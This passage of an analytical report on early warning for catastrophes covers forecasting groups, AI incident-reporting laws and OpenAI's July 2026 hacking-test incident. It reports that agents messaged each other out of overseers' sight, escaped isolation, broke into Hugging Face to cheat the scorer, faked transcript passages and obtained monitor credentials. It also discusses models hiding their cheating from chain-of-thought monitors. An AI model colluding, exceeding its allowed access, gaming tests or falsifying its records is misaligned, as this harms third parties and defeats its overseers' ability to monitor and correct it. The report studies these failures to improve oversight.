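| Iran attacks a Gulf state's oil facility by end of August | 12% | No | 0.01 |
| US and Iran resume nuclear talks by end of August | 33% | No | 0.11 |
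| Iran's supreme leader is killed or flees by end of 2025 | 58% | No | 0.34 |
| The Islamic Republic falls by end of 2025 | 51% | No | 0.26 |
| Nuclear detonation in the Middle East within 12 months | 0.4% | No | 0.00 |

The average Brier score is 0.19, close to the team's overall score. Without the two least likely events it rises to 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. A team can therefore improve its score a good deal by adding questions with obvious answers. Eight hurried forecasts about one war are far too few to judge the team by, and the supreme leader was killed two months after the deadline. A fairer test would compare Sentinel with other forecasters on the same questions on the same day.

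Like any Brier score, the average is a poor measure of accuracy on catastrophes. The 0.4% could have been ten times too high or too low without noticeably changing the average.

### Nobody on call

Sentinel's founders designed it as two teams. The forecasters would alert an emergency response team when they judged the risk "high enough", and then alert the public. The response team would be reservists who might gather data, build websites, or persuade officials and companies to act sooner. Early critics thought Sentinel should only forecast. Sempere and Sur replied that responders who work closely with forecasters can start faster, and that even one day could be worth a lot when the potential loss is extremely high.

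The response team has had one partial trial. In 2024 Sentinel convened some of its members during and after Iranian strikes on Israel, which the forecasters had anticipated a week ahead and again a day ahead. The members learned how to assemble faster but took no action. A few volunteers could probably have done little about a missile attack, which supports the commenter who had asked Zhang for examples of useful actions.

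By November 2025 the founders had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget and had put none of it into emergency response. They listed four things they would buy with more money.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Alert system, including its first year of operation | $130,000 |
| Head of emergency response | $150,000 a year |
| Emergency fund that the team could spend within 24 hours | $100,000 |
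| Three drills | $45,000 |

The total of $425,000 is five times the roughly $85,000 a year that Sentinel was then spending on forecasters. In 2026 Sentinel's website still called the response team "somewhat inactive". It listed nine members, two of whom also led the organisation, and said that the team might hire someone to run it.

The alert system would let people and organisations sign up for warnings by text message, phone call, email or messaging app. Volunteers would state their skills when they joined, so that the team could find someone like a virologist or a web developer within hours. The alerts would fix a weakness of Sentinel's weekly brief, which can be days late in a fast crisis. Sentinel also posts on social media between briefs, but people do not reliably see the posts.

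The team would need a clearer rule for phoning volunteers in the middle of the night than for choosing a coloured symbol. If it called them for every yellow brief, it would have called them in January over Greenland and again in March. Volunteers with jobs might tolerate one such call and leave after the third. The drills look like the most worthwhile item on the list because they would show how many reservists answer and how long they take. An alert system is of little use if few people answer and they take two days to do so.

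### A dashboard without an alarm

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, launched an automated alternative called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes AIRO as a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. Each model does its own web research, then submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their median. AIRO runs weekly, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

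FRI defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares the first medians with the answers that a panel of human experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

| By the end of | Any catastrophe: models | Any catastrophe: experts | Caused by AI: models | Caused by AI: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next 12 months | 0.04% | – | 0.01% | – |
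| 2030 | 1.1% | – | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 19% | 10% | 12.3% | 5% |

FRI argues for trusting the models because one of them matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. Models can also answer hundreds of questions every week without tiring, which removes one cause of alert fatigue. But forecasting skill may not carry over to catastrophes, whether the forecaster is a model or a person.

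The dashboard issues no alarm, and it would be hard to add a good one. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, the cost-loss threshold was one in 100,000. The models' estimate for the next year is 40 times that, so an alarm set at that threshold would never stop. The alarm would have to respond to a change in the estimate instead.

However, the estimate can change even when nothing has happened in the world, because FRI uses the four highest-scoring eligible models and that set changes as new models come out. At launch, the models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If a new model with an estimate of 7.5% had replaced the one at 1.5%, the median would have risen to at least 6.75%. An alarm would need to compare each model's forecasts with its own earlier ones.

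The models could also make the same mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, advises anyone who combines models to watch for correlated failures, and warns that live web searches can expose models to fabricated evidence. Four models that read the same false report are no more independent than the Nevada seismic stations that shared a faulty link. The survey notes that a forecasting error can cause an unnecessary alert if the software is allowed to send one. FRI avoids this by leaving people to decide what the numbers mean, but this requires someone to be watching the dashboard when the numbers change.

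In their 2025 post, Sentinel's founders contrasted their fast work with FRI's academic publications, which take months or years. AIRO weakens that contrast because it updates as often as Sentinel's brief. Sentinel's remaining advantage over a dashboard with a fixed list of questions is that its forecasters can notice a threat nobody has written a question about.

### The case for independent teams and its limits

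Sempere and Sur argue that governments are slow in a crisis and that emergency professionals are too sceptical of speculative risks. Their favourite example is VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned pharmacies during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout and quickly built a better list of available doses than the official one. It shows that private citizens can sometimes respond better than a state, but it is not evidence that they can give early warning, because everyone already knew about the pandemic.

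Canada's missing alerts are a better argument for independence. Sentinel can publish its brief without a senior official's approval, so its alert threshold cannot rise in the same way. The team also says that about half its forecasters lean left and half lean right, which could help its warnings reach people who distrust the other side. It cost around $300,000 a year in 2025, far less than a government agency, and would be worth the money if it were first to warn of a catastrophe even once.

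Sentinel's main limit is that it relies on public information, while the best evidence before an attack or an outbreak is often secret. Public clues can be enough, as when the United States evacuated staff from the Middle East shortly before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. But when an enemy hides its preparations, a team without private sources will usually know less than the governments it hopes to warn.

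The founders hope to spot a real threat early and then stake their reputation to get people to act. They cite Jacob Falkovich's essay *Seeing the Smoke*, which they think mattered in early 2020 because it gave readers permission to take COVID-19 seriously. A team that relies on its reputation has good reason to avoid false alarms, so it may wait too long to warn people. This team also has a reason to exaggerate, because it depends on readers and donors to survive and reports that its posts get more views when it detects more alarming signals. Published probabilities partly guard against both problems, because anyone can check them afterwards.

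Nobody has a duty to respond to a warning from Sentinel, as governments do when WHO asks them about an outbreak. Its newsletter had 3,936 subscribers in November 2025, including staff at AI companies and the US government. Its founders estimated that, with full funding, the project would cut the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster by 0.035 percentage points, but admitted that this might be too optimistic. The estimate depends heavily on what readers would do with a warning, and Sentinel has had little chance to find out. It could learn more now by asking a few of the organisations that want its alerts to write down how they would respond to one.

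## AI incidents: what triggers a report and who raises the alarm

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. The early signs usually appear inside the company that built the system, where an outside group such as Sentinel cannot see them. The company's staff therefore usually decide whether to raise the alarm, and internal rules and a few new laws set the threshold.

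The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's agreement. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also gained access to five customer datasets, according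 to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Eight weeks of signs

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date | Sign | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchanging messages through a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | No wider response |
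| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | Traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Crash of the shared service, which agents had taken over | Incident responders | Rebuilt the service and closed the known gaps; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | The public | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
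| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | Responders, after an automatic alert | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Responders | Told Hugging Face |

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, after the first three signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

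On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced the alert to a hacking test but wrongly concluded that it was harmless. Hacking tests are bound to set off security alarms, so most such alarms probably are harmless. In the American missile scare of 1979, tracing the alarm to a training scenario showed that no attack was under way. At OpenAI, however, the test itself was the source of the danger, so tracing the alert to it did not show that the agents were staying within bounds.

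Pausing the test would have been cheap. Suppose a day's pause cost $50,000 and a day's delay in responding to a real escape cost $5 million. Under the rule for when to wait for a check, staff should pause at once if the chance of a real escape is above about 1%. These figures are illustrative, but the actual costs would have to be very different to justify letting the test run while someone investigated.

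The responders in July treated a problem with the agents as a fault in the software. They repaired the shared service and told its manufacturer about the flaw, but they restarted the tests with models that had learned to look for such flaws. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route. Knowledge was also scattered, as it had been before Pearl Harbor. One team had seen the agents' messages in May and on-call staff had seen them in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were.

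Hugging Face discovered the break-in without OpenAI's help. In an announcement quoted by KQED, it reported more than 17,000 automated actions and said the attack fitted the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, as some did on 19 July, there would have been no outside victim to raise the alarm.

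### What the law counts as an incident

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident". California's is SB 53, New York's is the RAISE Act and Illinois's is SB 315. All three use nearly the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that "results in death or bodily injury"
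- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

The text published by the New York State Senate defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first three kinds of event require actual harm, so only the fourth can cover a near miss. The fourth excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an amendment to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

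The European Union's AI Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It defines a "serious incident" as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, adds reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

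| Law | Reporting duty applies from | Deadline | What starts the clock | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Discovery of an incident | Only some deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | Only some deception by a model |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | Only some deception by a model |
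| EU AI Act | August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Awareness that the model was involved | No |

California, New York and Illinois all shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. New York's governor first proposed California's 15-day deadline and its requirement that an incident had definitely taken place, but legislators won a faster deadline and a lower standard of proof, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that it is the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

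The Hugging Face break-in was not reportable under California's law, the only one of the three in force at the time. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could have applied.

METR's findings make that category a closer call than Snow's answer suggests. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR reported that agents had researched how to edit or fake the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small faked passages. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exemption for tests may not apply. But the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Small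 fakes also may not demonstrate a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research group, reviewed all three state laws and concluded that the answer was "far from clear".

A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI went public within two days of the alert on 19 July. The decisive question is whether the earlier signs should have triggered a report. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. A report would not have stopped the test by itself, and officials might have been as easily reassured as the on-call staff. But writing one would have forced somebody senior at OpenAI to read about the agents' messages.

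There is a good argument for a much lower legal threshold. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from disclosure under public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, so a false alarm would do little damage. The cost-loss rule favours a low threshold when an alert has little downside, which is why countries must tell WHO about events that only "may" be international emergencies. The AI laws keep reports equally confidential but mostly require them only when someone has been hurt.

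The number of near-miss reports looks manageable, although opponents can fairly object that "near miss" is hard to define for software and that a vague duty to report might bury the useful reports. According to Xinhua, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a dozen developers each had that many, they would file about a thousand reports, far fewer than disease-surveillance teams sort through. A more serious objection is that developers can only report what they notice. A company that faces penalties for late reports, but none for weak monitoring, has a reason not to look very hard.

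OpenAI itself now supports tougher rules, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws called the break-in "a warning shot to us all" and asked the companies to agree on a safety pact in the meantime, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

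Companies also set capability thresholds, which depend on what a model could do, even if it has never done it. New York's law requires large developers to publish a framework that defines these thresholds and the protections that go with them. The thresholds can work as early warnings because a model may cross one before anyone is harmed.

In August 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra, its next model, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger, according to Fortune (2026). This threshold led to a specific step by people who could take it, unlike the levels of the American terrorism colour code, which had no matching action for most people.

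Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR had estimated from the company's internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

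Acting on a forecast makes sense when protections take months to build. A team that waits until it has observed the danger is in effect using an alert threshold of 100%. Earthquake warnings are also based on predicted shaking. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast. A company could use its forecast to announce early that a threshold has been reached, when this suits it, or keep the forecast low to avoid the consequences. Publishing the forecast as a probability with a date would let others compare it with what happened.

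Announcing protections early can look like a false alarm. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them, which concerned help with making weapons. If nobody misuses the model, it will be hard to tell whether the protections were needed, because successful precautions can make a threat look smaller than it was (the preparedness paradox).

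### Thirty minutes to prove an alert false

Since the break-in, OpenAI has been extending a system in which AI monitors read agents' written reasoning (their chain of thought) and their actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Teams are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

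The test continued on 27 June because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, whereas the new rule would have required somebody to show that it was safe first. OpenAI says that the monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection methods after studying this incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate for them. People dismissed an alert in June, two weeks before the attack, so the duty to pause may matter more than the extra detection.

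How well the pause rule works will depend on how many alerts arrive. OpenAI's plan gives response times but not the expected number of alerts or reviewers. METR describes a single set of experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents ran in a day and the monitors wrongly paged staff about 1% of them, there would be 200 false alarms. At half an hour each, checking them would take 100 hours, or a full working day for more than twelve people. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take ten hours. At the 1% rate, staff would be under great pressure to dismiss each alert as a false positive, as nurses silence monitors.

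For METR's own investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. At one minute each, the messages and files alone would have taken one person about seven months to read. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Developers will have to do the same, so their reviewers will see mostly what one AI system has selected from another's output.

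The public sees even less. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. Some of the others may have been trivial, and no court has ruled on the claim, but the gap shows that the number of published incidents is a poor guide to how many occur.

### What carries over from older warning systems

Earthquake services can use decades of records to estimate how often large earthquakes happen. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, but they could build one of smaller failures, as pandemic forecasters can practise on ordinary outbreaks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies and wants companies to log such cases systematically.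 Axios reports that in the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Such a record would go out of date quickly, because the models keep changing. OpenAI found that its agents' attempts to probe and exploit their surroundings became more frequent during one training run, partly because training had rewarded some of those attempts. A base rate measured at the start of that run would have been too low by the end. A rate measured on last year's models may be even less accurate for this year's.

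Lists of indicators transfer better to AI incidents. In OpenAI's hacking test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. A monitoring team could have watched agents stuck on such tasks most closely, much as intelligence analysts watch the units that would have to move first.

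OpenAI could also easily remove this indicator by taking impossible tasks out of its tests, which would lower the number of break-in attempts. But that would remove a situation that shows how models behave under pressure, and customers may well give models impossible tasks.

A developer bears the burden of reporting an AI incident while much of the benefit goes to other people, as with a country that reports an outbreak. The developer also holds nearly all the evidence, and there is no equivalent of ProMED for experiments on a company's own computers.

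OpenAI published a detailed account of its own errors in August, and in November California sued it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the attorney general's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security. The lawsuit could lead other developers to publish less about their own errors. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. If the courts punished concealment more heavily than the original mistake, the case would encourage reporting.

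Employees can also raise alarms. Illinois will forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger, and will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The laws also let members of the public report incidents. These routes help only when the person who notices a sign understands it, and in May and June the people who saw the agents' messages apparently did not think the messages called for an alarm.

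Independent investigators can offset some of the developer's control, but so far they have worked by invitation. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response and its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where marked in the text. It also admits it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

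A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for such restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the NTSB, the American agency for transport accidents, has. The comparison is good because airlines cannot choose which crashes the NTSB examines. METR thought the visit set an excellent precedent. Both views can be right, since a voluntary inquiry is much better than none but still lets the company decide when the next one happens.

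METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 shows that public evidence can mislead. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, not because of safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A low risk estimate that depends on limited capability also goes out of date quickly, since each new model is more capable than the last.

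Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November assessment of research speed, saying it could help other developers go faster. This may be a sound reason, but readers still have to trust the conclusions without seeing that evidence, as a government does when it relies on a foreign spy service.

The hardest problem is that an AI system, like an enemy army, may behave differently when it is watched. METR found that the agents in the July test wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got their answers, so they worked on faking the transcripts instead of behaving better.

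Developers can rerun the same situation thousands of times and can often read the agent's reasoning, advantages that no intelligence agency has had. Israeli analysts in 1973 could not replay Egypt's exercise or read the orders behind it. OpenAI found that attempts to break into its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave models the instructions and software it uses for ordinary customers. It also found that the agents were very open in their reasoning about their attempts at deception.

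Models may not continue to reveal in their reasoning that they intend to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the penalty was strong enough, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A company that trains its models not to trigger its monitor could therefore get fewer alerts and mistakenly think that the models had improved. A fall in alerts is evidence of improvement only if a separate check that was not used in training also finds less cheating.

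The older principle of confirmation by two independent sensors applies here. If an agent can edit its transcript, the transcript and a monitor that reads it count as one source. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors finally receive, so those logs could serve as a second source. But in July the agents gained access to credentials for the company's own security-monitoring sensors. They might in future be able to disable a sensor, and silence would then be as misleading as it was for the Israeli commander who did not know that his listening devices were off.

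### Whether AI warnings have cried wolf

Sceptics often say the false alarms about AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no major developer paused and no catastrophe followed.

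The GPT-2 warning looks like a false alarm about that model. Two young researchers released their own copy of the full-size model in August 2019, and no wave of misuse followed, which weakens any argument that OpenAI's delay prevented harm. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right, so this was a low-probability warning that newspapers turned into a confident one. The type of misuse OpenAI described did become common later, with better models.

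The warnings of catastrophe are harder to grade. They mostly describe systems more capable than those of the time, and few included a probability and a deadline. Seven years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of low risk. If the yearly risk had been constant, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any figure up to about 35%. Critics are right that a warning no outcome could contradict deserves little credit, and that developers may gain from making their products sound powerful. These are reasons to give less weight to what companies say about their own models, and more to people with less to gain and to warnings that specify what should happen before the catastrophe.

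Some of those first steps have now happened. Researchers had long predicted that capable systems would cheat on their tests, get out of restricted environments and hide what they had done. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did all of these things without anyone telling them to attack another company. The incident confirms that part of the theory, just as swine flu would have if it had spread beyond Fort Dix in 1976. It does not show that a catastrophe will follow, because the damage was limited and the agents were trying to pass a test.

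Surveys give little sign that repeated warnings have made the public less concerned about AI. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. But people worry about AI for many reasons, including jobs and misinformation, and their own experience with the technology may have outweighed any fatigue from the warnings. The question also does not measure whether people would act on a specific alert, which is where the tornado studies found an effect.

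Hoes and Gilardi tested a related complaint, that dramatic warnings distract people from present harms, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In surveys with 10,800 people in total, participants read headlines about different kinds of AI risk. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. The surveys measured reactions to a few headlines at one moment, so they provide little evidence about the effect of hearing such warnings for years.

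The July break-in suggests that alarm fatigue is a bigger concern among the people on watch than among the public. Few members of the public could have acted on an alert on 27 June, whereas the on-call staff could have stopped the test. The staff also had good reason to expect that a hacking test would set off harmless alarms.
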